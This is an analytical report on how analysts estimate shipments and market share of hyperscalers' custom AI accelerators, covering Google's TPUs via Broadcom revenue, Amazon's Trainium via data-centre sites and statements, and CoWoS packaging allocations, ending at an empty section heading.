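# Shipments and market share of hyperscalers' custom AI accelerators

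## What custom AI accelerators are and how packaging capacity is used to count them

A custom AI accelerator is a chip that a company commissions for its own AI workloads instead of buying one off the shelf. Analysts usually call such a chip an ASIC, for application-specific integrated circuit, while the chip firms Broadcom and Marvell say XPU. The off-the-shelf alternative is the GPU, a general-purpose AI chip that Nvidia, and to a lesser extent AMD, sells to any buyer. Most custom accelerators belong to hyperscalers, the companies that run data centres at the largest scale. The main families are:

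- the TPU (Tensor Processing Unit), which Google uses itself and also rents to cloud customers such as the AI company Anthropic;
- Trainium and the older Inferentia, from Amazon, with Anthropic again the largest outside user;
- MTIA, which Meta runs alongside GPUs from Nvidia and AMD;
- Maia, from Microsoft;
- OpenAI's chip, with Broadcom as its design partner.

The main attraction of custom accelerators is their lower cost. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI chip sales, cites an estimate that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, sold for more than $20,000. Trainium2 has about two thirds of the H100's rated speed and a similar amount of memory, so on paper Amazon gets roughly three times as much arithmetic per dollar. This somewhat overstates Trainium2's advantage, because it compares Amazon's unit cost with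 Nvidia's selling price and probably leaves out much of what Amazon spends on its own chip designers. But Nvidia's gross margin is around 75%, so a hyperscaler that buys hundreds of thousands of chips has good reason to try to keep some of that margin.

Every hyperscaler relies on other companies to make these chips. Google decides the TPU's architecture, and Broadcom turns it into a physical design, orders production and sells Google the chips. MediaTek now does the same job for one TPU version. Amazon does more of the work itself through Annapurna Labs, the chip designer it bought, and pays Marvell and Alchip for help. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processor dies for all of them. These are the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and they are made on round wafers 300 mm across. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks that sit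 beside the processor. A packaging process called CoWoS then joins the dies and memory on a shared layer of wiring, the interposer, and mounts the assembly on a substrate. TSMC does most of this packaging, and the contract packagers ASE and Amkor do some of it.

### What counts as a chip

A chip leaves the packaging line, the buyer receives it, technicians install it in a rack, and it starts doing useful work. Press reports often don't distinguish between these four stages, though months can separate the first from the last. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* aims to count delivered chips, whether or not they are online. Company statements can be vaguer. In February 2026, Amazon said it had "landed" 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, which could mean that they had been delivered or that they were running.

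Counting dies instead of packages causes even more confusion, because a modern accelerator often has two dies in one package. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million GPUs of its current generation, Blackwell. As Epoch AI points out, Huang was counting dies, and each Blackwell package holds two, so the figure is 3 million packages. Comparing the 6 million with a count of TPU packages would overstate Nvidia's shipments relative to TPUs by a factor of two.

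Even an accurate count of packages gives equal weight to chips with very different performance, so analysts usually convert the count to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. By this measure, a million TPU v7s equal about 2.3 million H100s, and a million Trainium2s equal about 670,000. Because the measure uses peak specifications, it doesn't account for how well the software keeps the chip busy or whether memory or networking slows it down.

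### From wafers to chips

Few of the companies publish chip counts, so analysts estimate them in four ways. They multiply packaging capacity by the number of chips each unit of capacity can yield, or divide a supplier's revenue by an estimated price per chip. They also use occasional company statements and satellite images of data centres, or divide the gigawatts in an announced deal by the power each chip needs.

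Packaging became a favourite route because nearly every high-end accelerator goes through CoWoS and, for much of the boom, there was not enough of it. The arithmetic is short:

chips = CoWoS wafers allocated × packages per wafer × yield

Yield here means the share of packages that survive the process. The number of packages per wafer depends on the size of the interposer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates this number by arranging each accelerator's dies and memory stacks, calculating the rectangle they need and counting how many such rectangles fit on a 300 mm wafer. The wafer allocations come from people in the supply chain, mostly through investment banks.

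One of the fullest published sets is Morgan Stanley's, from May 2026. Chan, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain*, split that year's wafers as follows, with two Nvidia chips here for comparison:

| Chip | CoWoS wafers, 2026 | Packages per wafer | Implied chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v7 (Broadcom) | 145,000 | 16 | 2,320,000 |
| TPU v8i (Broadcom) | 80,000 | 12 | 960,000 |
| TPU v8t (MediaTek) | 40,000 | 20 | 800,000 |
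| Trainium3 | 100,000 | 17 | 1,700,000 |
| Maia 200 | 4,000 | 29 | 116,000 |
| Maia 300 | 5,000 | 11 | 55,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 390,000 | 14 | 5,460,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 260,000 | 8 | 2,080,000 |

Take Trainium3. None of the bank's customer lines shows 100,000 wafers. The figure seems to be a sum: 62,000 for Annapurna, 26,000 for Alchip and 12,000 of Marvell's 17,000. Multiply by 17 and the result is 1.7 million chips. There is no yield term, so either the 17 already means good packages or the analysts ignore the losses. Epoch AI puts the yield of CoWoS-S, the most mature variant, at 95% to 99%, which would lower the total to between 1.62 and 1.68 million. (Morgan Stanley has Annapurna's wafers on another variant, CoWoS-R, so that range is only a guide.)

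Package size affects the chip count more than yield does. Fitting one fewer Trainium3 package on each wafer removes 100,000 chips, or 6%. If Trainium3 were as big as the TPU v8i, which fits 12 to a wafer, the same allocation would produce 1.2 million chips. Because package sizes differ, a customer's share of CoWoS wafers is also a poor estimate of its share of chips. A wafer holds 29 of Microsoft's Maia 200s but only eight Nvidia Rubins.

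Capacity headlines can also mislead because they usually quote wafers per month at the end of a year. Chan and colleagues expected the combined capacity of TSMC and the other packagers to grow from 93,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 170,000 at the end of 2026. Multiplying the later figure by twelve gives 2.04 million wafers. Assuming steady growth between the two gives about 1.58 million for 2026, much closer to the 1.48 million that the bank allotted to customers. Those 1.48 million include 90,000 wafers for Nvidia's Vera, which is a general-purpose processor, not an accelerator.

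### How well it has worked

In February 2025, according to Epoch AI, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's CoWoS allocations to predict about 1.1 million Trainium2 and 180,000 Trainium3 chips for that year. Amazon's later figure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips covers the whole period since the chip's launch in 2024. Epoch AI places about 300,000 of those in 2024, which leaves 1.1 million for 2025, in line with the forecast. That is about as accurate as such forecasts get, given that most of the year remained when the bank made it. However, this check is not fully independent of packaging data, because the 2024 portion relies on estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how fast Trainium packaging grew.

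The number of Trainium3 chips remains unresolved. The chip became generally available only in December 2025, Amazon gave no count, and Epoch AI left it out of its totals for lack of evidence.

As a broader check, Epoch AI runs the formula backwards. It starts from chip counts, which for Google, Nvidia and AMD it derives largely from revenue, and calculates how many wafers those chips must have used. For Google in 2025 it gets 81,000, against Global Semi Research's 80,000, and for AMD it gets 55,000, against JPMorgan's 52,000. This agreement is some evidence for the estimates, because a revenue model and a supply-chain leak could easily have given very different results. Other estimates are further apart. For Nvidia in 2025, Morgan Stanley's 425,000 wafers is 13% above Epoch AI's 377,000, and JPMorgan's 96,000 for Broadcom is well above Epoch AI's figure for Google.

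### Where it breaks

Forecasts change much more than these estimates, which cover past years or chips already in production. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley expected demand for 1 million CoWoS wafers in 2026, including 595,000 for Nvidia, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). By May 2026 the bank had raised those figures to 1.48 million and 875,000. In that May update alone, Chan and colleagues cut Marvell's allocation from 37,000 wafers to 17,000 and raised MediaTek's from 30,000 to 40,000. TrendForce had earlier relayed a Taiwanese newspaper report of MediaTek's wafers for Google doubling from 10,000 to 20,000.

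Forecasts for 2027 have also shifted. Within three weeks of the May update, Chan, Yen and colleagues, in *Taiwan Computex preview*, raised their forecast of TSMC's monthly capacity in 2027 from 170,000 wafers to 200,000. In July, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributed a similar number to market chatter. Equipment makers were then still waiting for TSMC to allocate its orders for tools that take seven to nine months to arrive.

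Banks also have different sources. According to iTiger, JPMorgan estimated that Broadcom would get 230,000 wafers in 2026 and MediaTek 18,000, and expected 3.7 million TPUs. Morgan Stanley's three TPU rows add up to 4.08 million. People outside the supply chain cannot audit either bank's estimates.

Broadcom's wafer allocation is hard to attribute because several customers share it. An earlier Morgan Stanley allocation, reported by GMT8 Press, had Broadcom reserving 145,000 wafers for Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Wu (2025), in *AI ASIC Outlook*, a report from the market researcher Counterpoint, adds Apple to Broadcom's pipeline. The May 2026 figures give Broadcom 290,000 wafers, but its two TPU rows use only 225,000, and the other 65,000 are not assigned to a product. Counting those wafers as Google's, at 16 packages each, would add about a million chips to the TPU count, some or all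 of which may belong to other customers.

Timing adds a smaller error. Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before it ships, with a plausible range of six to ten weeks. If output were level, about 15% of the chips that entered packaging in 2026 would ship in 2027. The share is higher when output is rising steeply, so counting a year's wafers overstates that year's shipments.

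Some chips will bypass TSMC's packaging lines. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts that TSMC will package 85.8% of high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, leaving about one in seven to others. Part of that remainder may still be CoWoS-type work at ASE or Amkor, which Morgan Stanley's tables include. CoWoS counts exclude Intel's rival process, EMIB, however, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* links to a report that Google will use EMIB for a coming TPU. Morgan Stanley's September 2026 forecast, reported in 金融界's *大摩回击“AI资本开支见顶论”，预计2028年AI半导体资本开支继续“超车”，2.5D封装产能再增50%* (2026), now counts EMIB-T and CoPoS, a newer TSMC process, together with CoWoS. It puts their combined average capacity at 250,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 374,000 in 2028. Counting only CoWoS would miss part of that growth, and perhaps a whole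 generation of TPU.

The main problem with this method is that a CoWoS allocation predicts output only while CoWoS is the scarcest input. Epoch AI estimates that the four big US designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used 99% of CoWoS supply in the first quarter of 2025 but only 83% to 86% in the later quarters. Their share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose, reaching 97% by the last quarter. From then on, a CoWoS wafer allocation was closer to an upper limit on output than a forecast of it.

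In 2026 the shortages spread beyond packaging. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), but processor dies were becoming scarce too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes all the main accelerator families moving that year to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, whose capacity had until then gone mostly to phone and PC chips. By September TSMC was reallocating capacity, and Annapurna had obtained more at 3 nanometres, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. A month later DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) described the bottleneck as shifting again, to HBM, the many-layered circuit boards that carry the chips, high-end package substrates, and T-Glass, the low-expansion glass cloth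 that keeps those substrates flat.

*Morgan Stanley Trims Amazon's 2027 Trainium3 Forecast to 2 Million Chips* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December the bank cut its 2027 estimate for Trainium3 from 2.38 million chips to 2 million but kept its 2026 estimate at 1.7 million. The bank's reasons were components, data-centre infrastructure and competition for 3-nanometre wafers, none of which the packaging formula includes.

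## Google's TPU shipments, worked out from Broadcom's revenue

Google does not disclose how many TPUs it receives. Broadcom, which sells Google most of them, reports its revenue from AI chips every quarter. Analysts therefore estimate how much of that revenue comes from TPUs and divide that amount by the price of a chip.

| Broadcom's fiscal period | AI chip revenue |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.2 billion |
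| 2025 | $20 billion |
| 2026, first quarter (to 1 February) | $8.4 billion |
| 2026, second quarter (to early May) | $10.8 billion |
| 2026, third quarter (to 2 August) | $16.7 billion |
| 2026, fourth quarter (to about 1 November) | $21.7 billion (company guidance) |

The annual figures come from Epoch AI and the first-quarter figure from TrendForce. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Q3 2026* (2026) gives the third-quarter figure and the fourth-quarter guidance. Broadcom reports its fourth-quarter results on 9 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Revenue Climbs 103% to $115.8 Billion; Broadcom AI Revenue Jumps 221%* (2026).

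Broadcom's AI chip revenue covers custom accelerators and the networking chips that connect them. In 2024 and 2025 Broadcom put accelerators at roughly 65% to 70% of the total. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports from the earnings call that the share was 73% in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. That comes to $12.2 billion of accelerator revenue in three months, as much as Broadcom earned from all its AI chips in fiscal 2024.

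### Epoch AI's model

Epoch AI estimates Google's portion of Broadcom's accelerator revenue by subtracting what other customers spent. For fiscal 2024, accelerator revenue comes to $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

For fiscal 2025, Epoch AI relies on rougher evidence. Google's capital spending rose by about 75%, and if its spending with Broadcom grew at the same rate, it would have reached $12 billion to $13 billion. Estimates that Google made up 90% of Broadcom's accelerator revenue give about $12 billion, and other analysts' models range from $11 billion to $13 billion. Counterpoint Research's *Custom XPUs Driving Broadcom's Growth into 2026 and Beyond* lists ByteDance as a likely third customer in 2025. If ByteDance was already buying in 2024, Epoch AI's figure for Google that year mistakenly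 includes ByteDance's purchases.

Google's price per chip is not public either, so Epoch AI builds one up from the cost of the parts. It estimates the cost of the processor dies from wafer prices, die sizes and yields. To that it adds the HBM, the CoWoS packaging, and the remaining hardware, assembly and testing. Then it applies Broadcom's gross margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

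At a 60% margin, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. The results for the recent generations are:

| TPU | Production cost | Price to Google | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | $1,100–1,500 | $2,700–4,500 | $3,400 |
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 |
| v6e (Trillium) | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 |

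Most of the uncertainty in the Ironwood price comes from the margin. At a production cost of $5,050, the middle of the range, a 50% margin gives a price of $10,100 and a 65% margin gives $14,400. Those two prices span nearly the whole published range. The evidence on margins is thin. In early 2024 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's as a whole, then about 75%. During 2025 Broadcom said accelerators earned less than that, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026 Tan rejected a suggestion of 45% to 50%. Epoch AI settled on about 60%.

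Outside estimates of the Ironwood price differ too. The Information reported $12,000 and one analyst $13,000, but a semiconductor research firm put it at only $8,000. That firm's prices for the three previous chips match Epoch AI's. At $8,000 each, the same revenue would imply 50% more Ironwoods.

The last input is the mix of TPU generations, for which Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts. It assumes that Broadcom switches quickly from one TPU to the next, with far less overlap than Nvidia has between its GPUs. But the large training chips and the cheaper inference chips follow separate sequences, so a v5p and a v6e can be in production together. Epoch AI then runs many simulations with different plausible values for revenue, margin, cost and mix, and reports the median and a 90% interval.

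The mix of TPU generations affects estimated computing power much more than the estimated chip count. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions, mainly to reflect faster moves by Google to new generations. This raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36%, but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%.

### TPU counts from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates from that revision add up as follows, in thousands of chips:

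| TPU | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4 and v4i | 206 (131–292) | – | – |
| v5e | 796 (567–1,074) | 1,451 (963–2,054) | 96 (61–138) |
| v5p | 15 (7–22) | 522 (343–731) | 128 (52–203) |
| v6e | – | 214 (134–314) | 2,050 (1,573–2,594) |
| v7 | – | – | 80 (38–123) |
| **All** | **1,016 (705–1,389)** | **2,187 (1,440–3,099)** | **2,355 (1,724–3,058)** |

The ranges in brackets are sums of the quarterly 90% intervals. They are probably too wide, especially in the bottom row, because errors partly cancel. If Google bought fewer v5e chips than the model assumes, it had more money left for v5p.

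The 2025 column stops at the end of Broadcom's fiscal year. If shipments continued at October's rate through December, the calendar-year total would be about 2.9 million.

In 2024 the typical TPU shipped was a v5e, which has a fifth of an H100's rated speed. By 2025 it was a v6e, which has more than nine tenths of an H100's speed. So although only 8% more chips shipped in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024, they had three times the total computing power, about 2.2 million H100-equivalents compared with 730,000.

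### The third quarter of 2026

The simplest estimate for the latest reported quarter treats every Broadcom accelerator as an Ironwood:

$16.7 billion × 73% ÷ $12,000 ≈ 1.0 million chips

Epoch AI's own estimate is lower. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, up about 65% from the previous quarter, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. That averages 2.5 H100s per chip, slightly more than Ironwood's 2.3. The difference may be because Broadcom had begun shipping the newer TPU 8i (v8i in Morgan Stanley's table), or only because both totals are rounded.

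Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter of 2025 was about 780,000 TPUs, so the number of chips barely changed in a year while their computing power grew about two and a half times. Tan said that accelerator shipments had more than tripled, or grown more than 3.5 times in the version given by TIKR's *Google, Anthropic and OpenAI Just Locked In Broadcom's Q3 Earnings Through 2028*, but he was almost certainly talking about dollars rather than the number of chips. Accelerator revenue rose from about $3.4 billion to $12.2 billion, a factor of 3.6. Ironwood costs Google about three times as much as the v6e it replaced, so most of the extra money went into more expensive chips.

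Several things could explain the gap between 1.0 million and 800,000:

- **Other customers.** Some of the revenue comes from accelerators for Meta, OpenAI and others. HSBC expected Google to make up 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026, which would cut the simple count to about 790,000. The close match with Josh You's figure may be luck, since HSBC's share is for the whole year and may not include Anthropic's direct purchases.
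- **Whole racks.** Broadcom sells some TPUs to Anthropic in finished racks, at about $25,000 per chip. A billion dollars of rack revenue therefore represents 40,000 chips, but dividing by $12,000 gives 83,000.
- **Cheaper chips.** Any v6e chips still shipping would push the count up, because a billion dollars buys about 240,000 of them. The TPU 8i probably works the other way. Its package is larger than Ironwood's, so it may well cost more.
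- **Different quarters.** Broadcom's third quarter ended on 2 August. Epoch AI normally converts its estimates to calendar quarters, and nearly two thirds of July to September falls in Broadcom's fourth quarter, when revenue was due to be higher. On that basis the simple figure rises to about 1.2 million, leaving a bigger gap to explain.

Memory could matter more than any of these. Millward writes that Broadcom does not supply memory to its customers, whereas Epoch AI's price includes HBM. Millward may mean only that Broadcom doesn't manufacture memory. But if Google buys the HBM separately, Broadcom's revenue per chip is much lower than $12,000. An Ironwood has 192 GB of HBM, which costs about $2,900 at $15 per GB, the middle of Epoch AI's range. Without the HBM, and at the same margin, Broadcom's price would be about $5,400 and the simple count for the quarter would be 2.2 million. That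 count is hard to reconcile with Morgan Stanley's wafer allocation, which implies about 3.3 million Broadcom TPUs for all of 2026, because Broadcom would have shipped two thirds of them in one quarter. The $12,000 price, including memory, is therefore the better assumption.

The average price used to estimate shipments may not stay accurate for long. *Google outlines AI compute expansion, speeds TPU cycle to 6 months* (Lin, 2026) reports that Google has shortened the interval between TPU generations, so the price will change more often and the mix of chips will be harder to guess.

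### TPUs sold to Anthropic

Until recently nearly all TPUs went into Google's own data centres, for its own use or for rent. In October 2025 Google and Anthropic confirmed a deal for up to a million TPUs. In *TPUv7*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) write that Anthropic would buy 400,000 Ironwood TPUs from Broadcom, in finished racks worth about $10 billion, and put them in data centres that other firms run for it. It would rent the other 600,000 through Google Cloud, in a contract that SemiAnalysis valued at $42 billion.

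The price of an Ironwood TPU depends on the transaction. Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for the chip, Anthropic pays about $25,000 for one in a rack, and Google earns about $70,000 from renting one out over the life of the contract. Shipments can be estimated by dividing revenue by a chip price only if the two come from the same kind of transaction.

When Broadcom disclosed a $10 billion order from an unnamed fourth customer in September 2025, Counterpoint Research thought the customer was OpenAI. It was Anthropic, which later ordered another $11 billion worth, according to *Anthropic's $21B Broadcom Order Signals TPU Momentum vs Nvidia* (2025). For a few months, an analyst who attributed the first order to OpenAI and subtracted it from Broadcom's TPU revenue would have left 400,000 TPUs out of the count. At the same price per chip, the second order would cover about 440,000 more.

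Broadcom said on its second-quarter call, according to the text published by VectorShift, that it had agreed in April 2026 to give Anthropic access to another five gigawatts of TPU computing, beginning in 2027. The first million chips came to a little over one gigawatt. At that ratio, five gigawatts would take somewhat under 5 million chips, or fewer if the new generations use more power per chip.

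Google now sells complete TPU systems too. Alphabet, its parent company, began delivering them to customers' data centres in the second quarter of 2026 and expects most of the revenue in 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, also from SemiAnalysis, estimate these sales at about $1.2 billion in that quarter. At their estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt, that is only about 34 megawatts, or some tens of thousands of chips.

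Kan and colleagues expect this to change quickly, with more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 going directly to Anthropic, not counting those it rents. These sales could also lead to double counting, because a TPU that Google buys from Broadcom and resells in a system appears in both companies' revenue.

### TPUs that Broadcom doesn't sell

A count based on Broadcom's revenue leaves out any TPUs that Google orders through other companies, mainly MediaTek. Sources disagree about which chip MediaTek supplies. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026) describes the TPU 8t, for training, as Broadcom's design and the TPU 8i, for inference, as MediaTek's, with both due in late 2027.

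Broadcom's account contradicts this. Millward reports that the company began production shipments of the TPU 8i in the quarter ending 2 August 2026. Morgan Stanley's wafer table also lists the 8i under Broadcom and the 8t under MediaTek. The Next Web seems to have swapped the two partners, and its date is wrong for at least the 8i.

Broadcom's revenue and Josh You's figure of 800,000 both leave out MediaTek's TPUs, which are numerous enough to matter. Morgan Stanley's allocation implies 800,000 MediaTek TPUs in 2026, a fifth of its total. JPMorgan's smaller estimate of MediaTek's wafers would make about 360,000. Google is also in talks with Marvell about another inference TPU, according to The Next Web, which would mean checking Marvell's accounts as well as Broadcom's and MediaTek's.

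### Forecasts for 2026 to 2028

Published forecasts are fairly close for 2026 and far apart after that, in millions of TPUs:

| Source | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES | about 3.4 (implied) | 8.0 | – |
| JPMorgan | 3.7 | – | – |
| Morgan Stanley, from wafers | 4.1 | – | – |
| Forecasts reported by Jon Peddie | about 4 | 5 | 7 |
| The Next Web | 4.3 | 10 | more than 35 |

DIGITIMES, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley make their own forecasts. Peddie, in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*, relays production forecasts and notes that the one for 2026 had recently doubled from about 2 million. The Next Web credits its numbers to Google but cites no statement by the company. *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units* gives the same figures as The Next Web for 2026 and 2028 without naming a forecaster. These figures probably come from an analyst, since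 Google doesn't publish even its past volumes.

Broadcom's revenue gives a rough check on the 2026 forecasts. The company expects $58 billion from AI chips in the fiscal year, according to TIKR. If 70% of that is accelerators at $12,000 each, Broadcom would ship 3.4 million chips, of which 2.6 million would be Google's, based on HSBC's estimate of its share. Adding MediaTek's TPUs gives a total of between 3.0 million and 4.2 million. The calendar-year total should be a few hundred thousand higher, because it includes November and December 2026 in place of the much slower end of 2025. All the forecasts for 2026 are therefore possible, though 4.3 million requires most of the assumptions to be at the high end.

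The highest forecast for 2027 is double the lowest, partly because the forecasts were made at different times. Peddie's figures date from when Anthropic's commitment was still a million TPUs and Meta was still negotiating to buy some. In August, *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (Duprey, 2026) reported a more recent forecast that is close to DIGITIMES's. Given Anthropic's extra five gigawatts, 5 million now looks too low.

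The 35 million figure is much harder to believe. Both sources give it as a yearly total. At Ironwood's 16 packages per wafer, 35 million chips would need about 2.2 million wafers, half of the advanced packaging capacity that Morgan Stanley forecasts for the whole industry in 2028. The next TPUs will probably be larger, since TechSpot reports that the ninth generation will have four compute dies. If eight packages fit on a wafer, as with Nvidia's Rubin, Google would need nearly all of that capacity.

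The 35 million figure makes more sense as a running total through 2028. Epoch AI's estimates from 2023, extended to the end of 2025, come to about 6 million TPUs. The Next Web's figures for 2026 and 2027 bring the total to about 20 million, which leaves roughly 15 million for 2028. TechSpot reports that the brokerage Fubon forecasts 12 million to 15 million ninth-generation TPUs by 2028, so the remainder matches the top of that range. This doesn't prove that the original forecaster meant a cumulative figure, but 35 million is not reliable as a forecast of one year's shipments.

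## Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI: estimates from company statements, sites and power

Analysts can estimate Google's chip purchases from one supplier's accounts, but not Amazon's, because Amazon splits the work on Trainium between its own designers and several contractors. They have relied instead on Amazon's statements and on evidence from its data centres, which in early 2026 gave estimates more than a million chips apart. Estimates for Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI are rougher because those companies have said less.

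### Project Rainier and the count of Trainium2

Project Rainier is a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Methodology* tracks two of its sites, at New Carlisle in Indiana and Madison in Mississippi, using satellite images and Amazon's statements. It estimates that at the end of 2025 New Carlisle held about 714,000 Trainium2 chips and Madison about 320,000. To get from those sites to all the Trainium2 chips in the world takes two more assumptions:

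total Trainium2 = chips at the two sites ÷ (Rainier's share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2)

Epoch AI assumed that Rainier accounted for 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium capacity. The upper limit comes from a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's capacity in early 2025, mostly before the Rainier sites opened, was about 15% of its year-end level. Epoch AI also assumed that Anthropic accounted for 60% to 90% of all Trainium2, which it calls a rough guess. SemiAnalysis had put Anthropic's needs well above Amazon's own, and Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 also rose 150% in one quarter as Rainier came online.

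These ranges allow very different totals:

| Chips at the two sites | Rainier's share of Anthropic's chips | Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 | Total Trainium2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 million | 70% | 60% | 2.5 million |
| 1.03 million | 77.5% | 75% | 1.8 million |
| 1.03 million | 85% | 90% | 1.4 million |
| 820,000 | 77.5% | 75% | 1.4 million |

In January 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of 2.5 million chips. In February Amazon (2026) reported 1.4 million, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said "over 1.4 million" on the earnings call, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the switch to 1.4 million on 23 March. The correction removed 1.1 million chips, or about 730,000 H100-equivalents. A later version of Epoch AI's site model estimates 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 million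 to 2.7 million, which puts Amazon's figure near the bottom of the range.

Any of the three inputs could have been wrong. If the site count was right, both shares must have been near the top of their ranges. The site count is more likely to be wrong, particularly at New Carlisle. Amazon had confirmed nearly 500,000 chips there by October 2025 and planned a million by the end of the year, and Epoch AI's figure of 714,000 is between the two. But in February Amazon still gave Rainier's size as "500,000+", and it often uses "Rainier" to mean New Carlisle alone. Using 500,000 for New Carlisle in the formula, and the middle value for everything else, gives 1.4 million (the last row of the table).

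Epoch AI's own timeline also suggests that the site estimates counted chips before they arrived. Epoch AI estimates 300,000 Trainium2s for 2024 and now assigns another 450,000 to the first half of 2025. The total of 750,000 is exactly the number it had placed at the two Rainier sites by the middle of 2025, so both estimates can be right only if every Trainium2 made up to then went to Rainier. Satellite images can show that a building is finished and its cooling equipment is in place, but the racks inside may still be arriving.

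Anthropic's share, by contrast, looks about right. 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026), a report on Amazon's cloud conference in December, says that Anthropic's Claude models run on more than a million Trainium2s. If Amazon added few Trainium2s during 2026, that is at least 71% of the 1.4 million. The evidence against the estimate for New Carlisle is still circumstantial, because "500,000+" is a minimum and Amazon may have repeated an old number.

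Amazon's figure of 1.4 million also has a margin of error, which Epoch AI suggests is about 10%, partly because Amazon made the statement five weeks after the year ended.

### Older chips and Trainium3

The number of older Amazon chips is much less certain, though it matters less. Epoch AI measured the bars in a SemiAnalysis chart and found that production of Trainium1 and Inferentia in 2024 was about 14% of Trainium2 production over 2024 and 2025. Given 1.4 million Trainium2s, that is about 200,000 older chips. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips of all kinds in 2024. Subtracting 300,000 Trainium2s leaves a million older chips, five times the figure based on the SemiAnalysis chart.

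Omdia may have counted far more Trainium2s, since its split between the generations isn't known. Trainium1 and Inferentia2 each have only about 30% of a Trainium2's rated speed. A million of the older chips would make up a little under a fifth of the computing power in Amazon's custom chips at the end of 2025, and 200,000 would make up about 4%.

Trainium3 shipments are less well documented. Amazon began shipping the chip at the start of 2026, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), and expected customers to have committed to nearly all of the supply by mid-year. The closest figure to a count comes from Amazon's first-quarter results, in which the company said it had landed more than 2.1 million AI chips of all makes in twelve months. Over half were Trainium, which means at least 1.05 million. On Epoch AI's timeline, about 900,000 had arrived by December 2025, leaving at least 150,000 Trainium2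 and Trainium3 chips for the first three months of 2026.

In October Jassy gave a newer figure. Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, reports the remark that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds. There are 31.5 million seconds in a year, so the annual rate is:

31.5 million ÷ 14 ≈ 2.25 million accelerators

Jassy said "AI accelerator", not Trainium, so the figure almost certainly includes Nvidia's GPUs. Amazon had announced in the spring that it would deploy more than a million Nvidia GPUs, starting in 2026. If Trainium is still only a little over half of the total, Amazon is installing about 1.2 million Trainium chips a year. Morgan Stanley's packaging-based estimate of 1.7 million Trainium3s for 2026 would require Trainium to be three quarters of the total. Timing could explain part of the gap, because chips packaged late in 2026 will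 go into racks in 2027. But Jassy's remark fits a number below 1.7 million more easily than one above it.

The 2.1 million chips in the year to spring 2026 average one every 15 seconds, so the remark implies that by October Amazon was installing accelerators only about 7% faster. As with Google's TPUs, most of the growth in computing power now has to come from more powerful chips.

Later generations will make a plain count of "Trainium chips" less useful. On 1 December Amazon introduced Trainium3SR. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) describes it as a system that pairs Trainium3, which reads the user's prompt, with a second chip, which generates the answer. The second chip keeps its memory (SRAM) on the processor, so an analyst working from HBM supply would miss it. The system is only in limited preview so far. Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027 with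 ten times Trainium3's computing power, according to 金融界, so one-tenth as many would match the total computing power of all the Trainium3s made in 2026.

### What the $25 billion run rate covers

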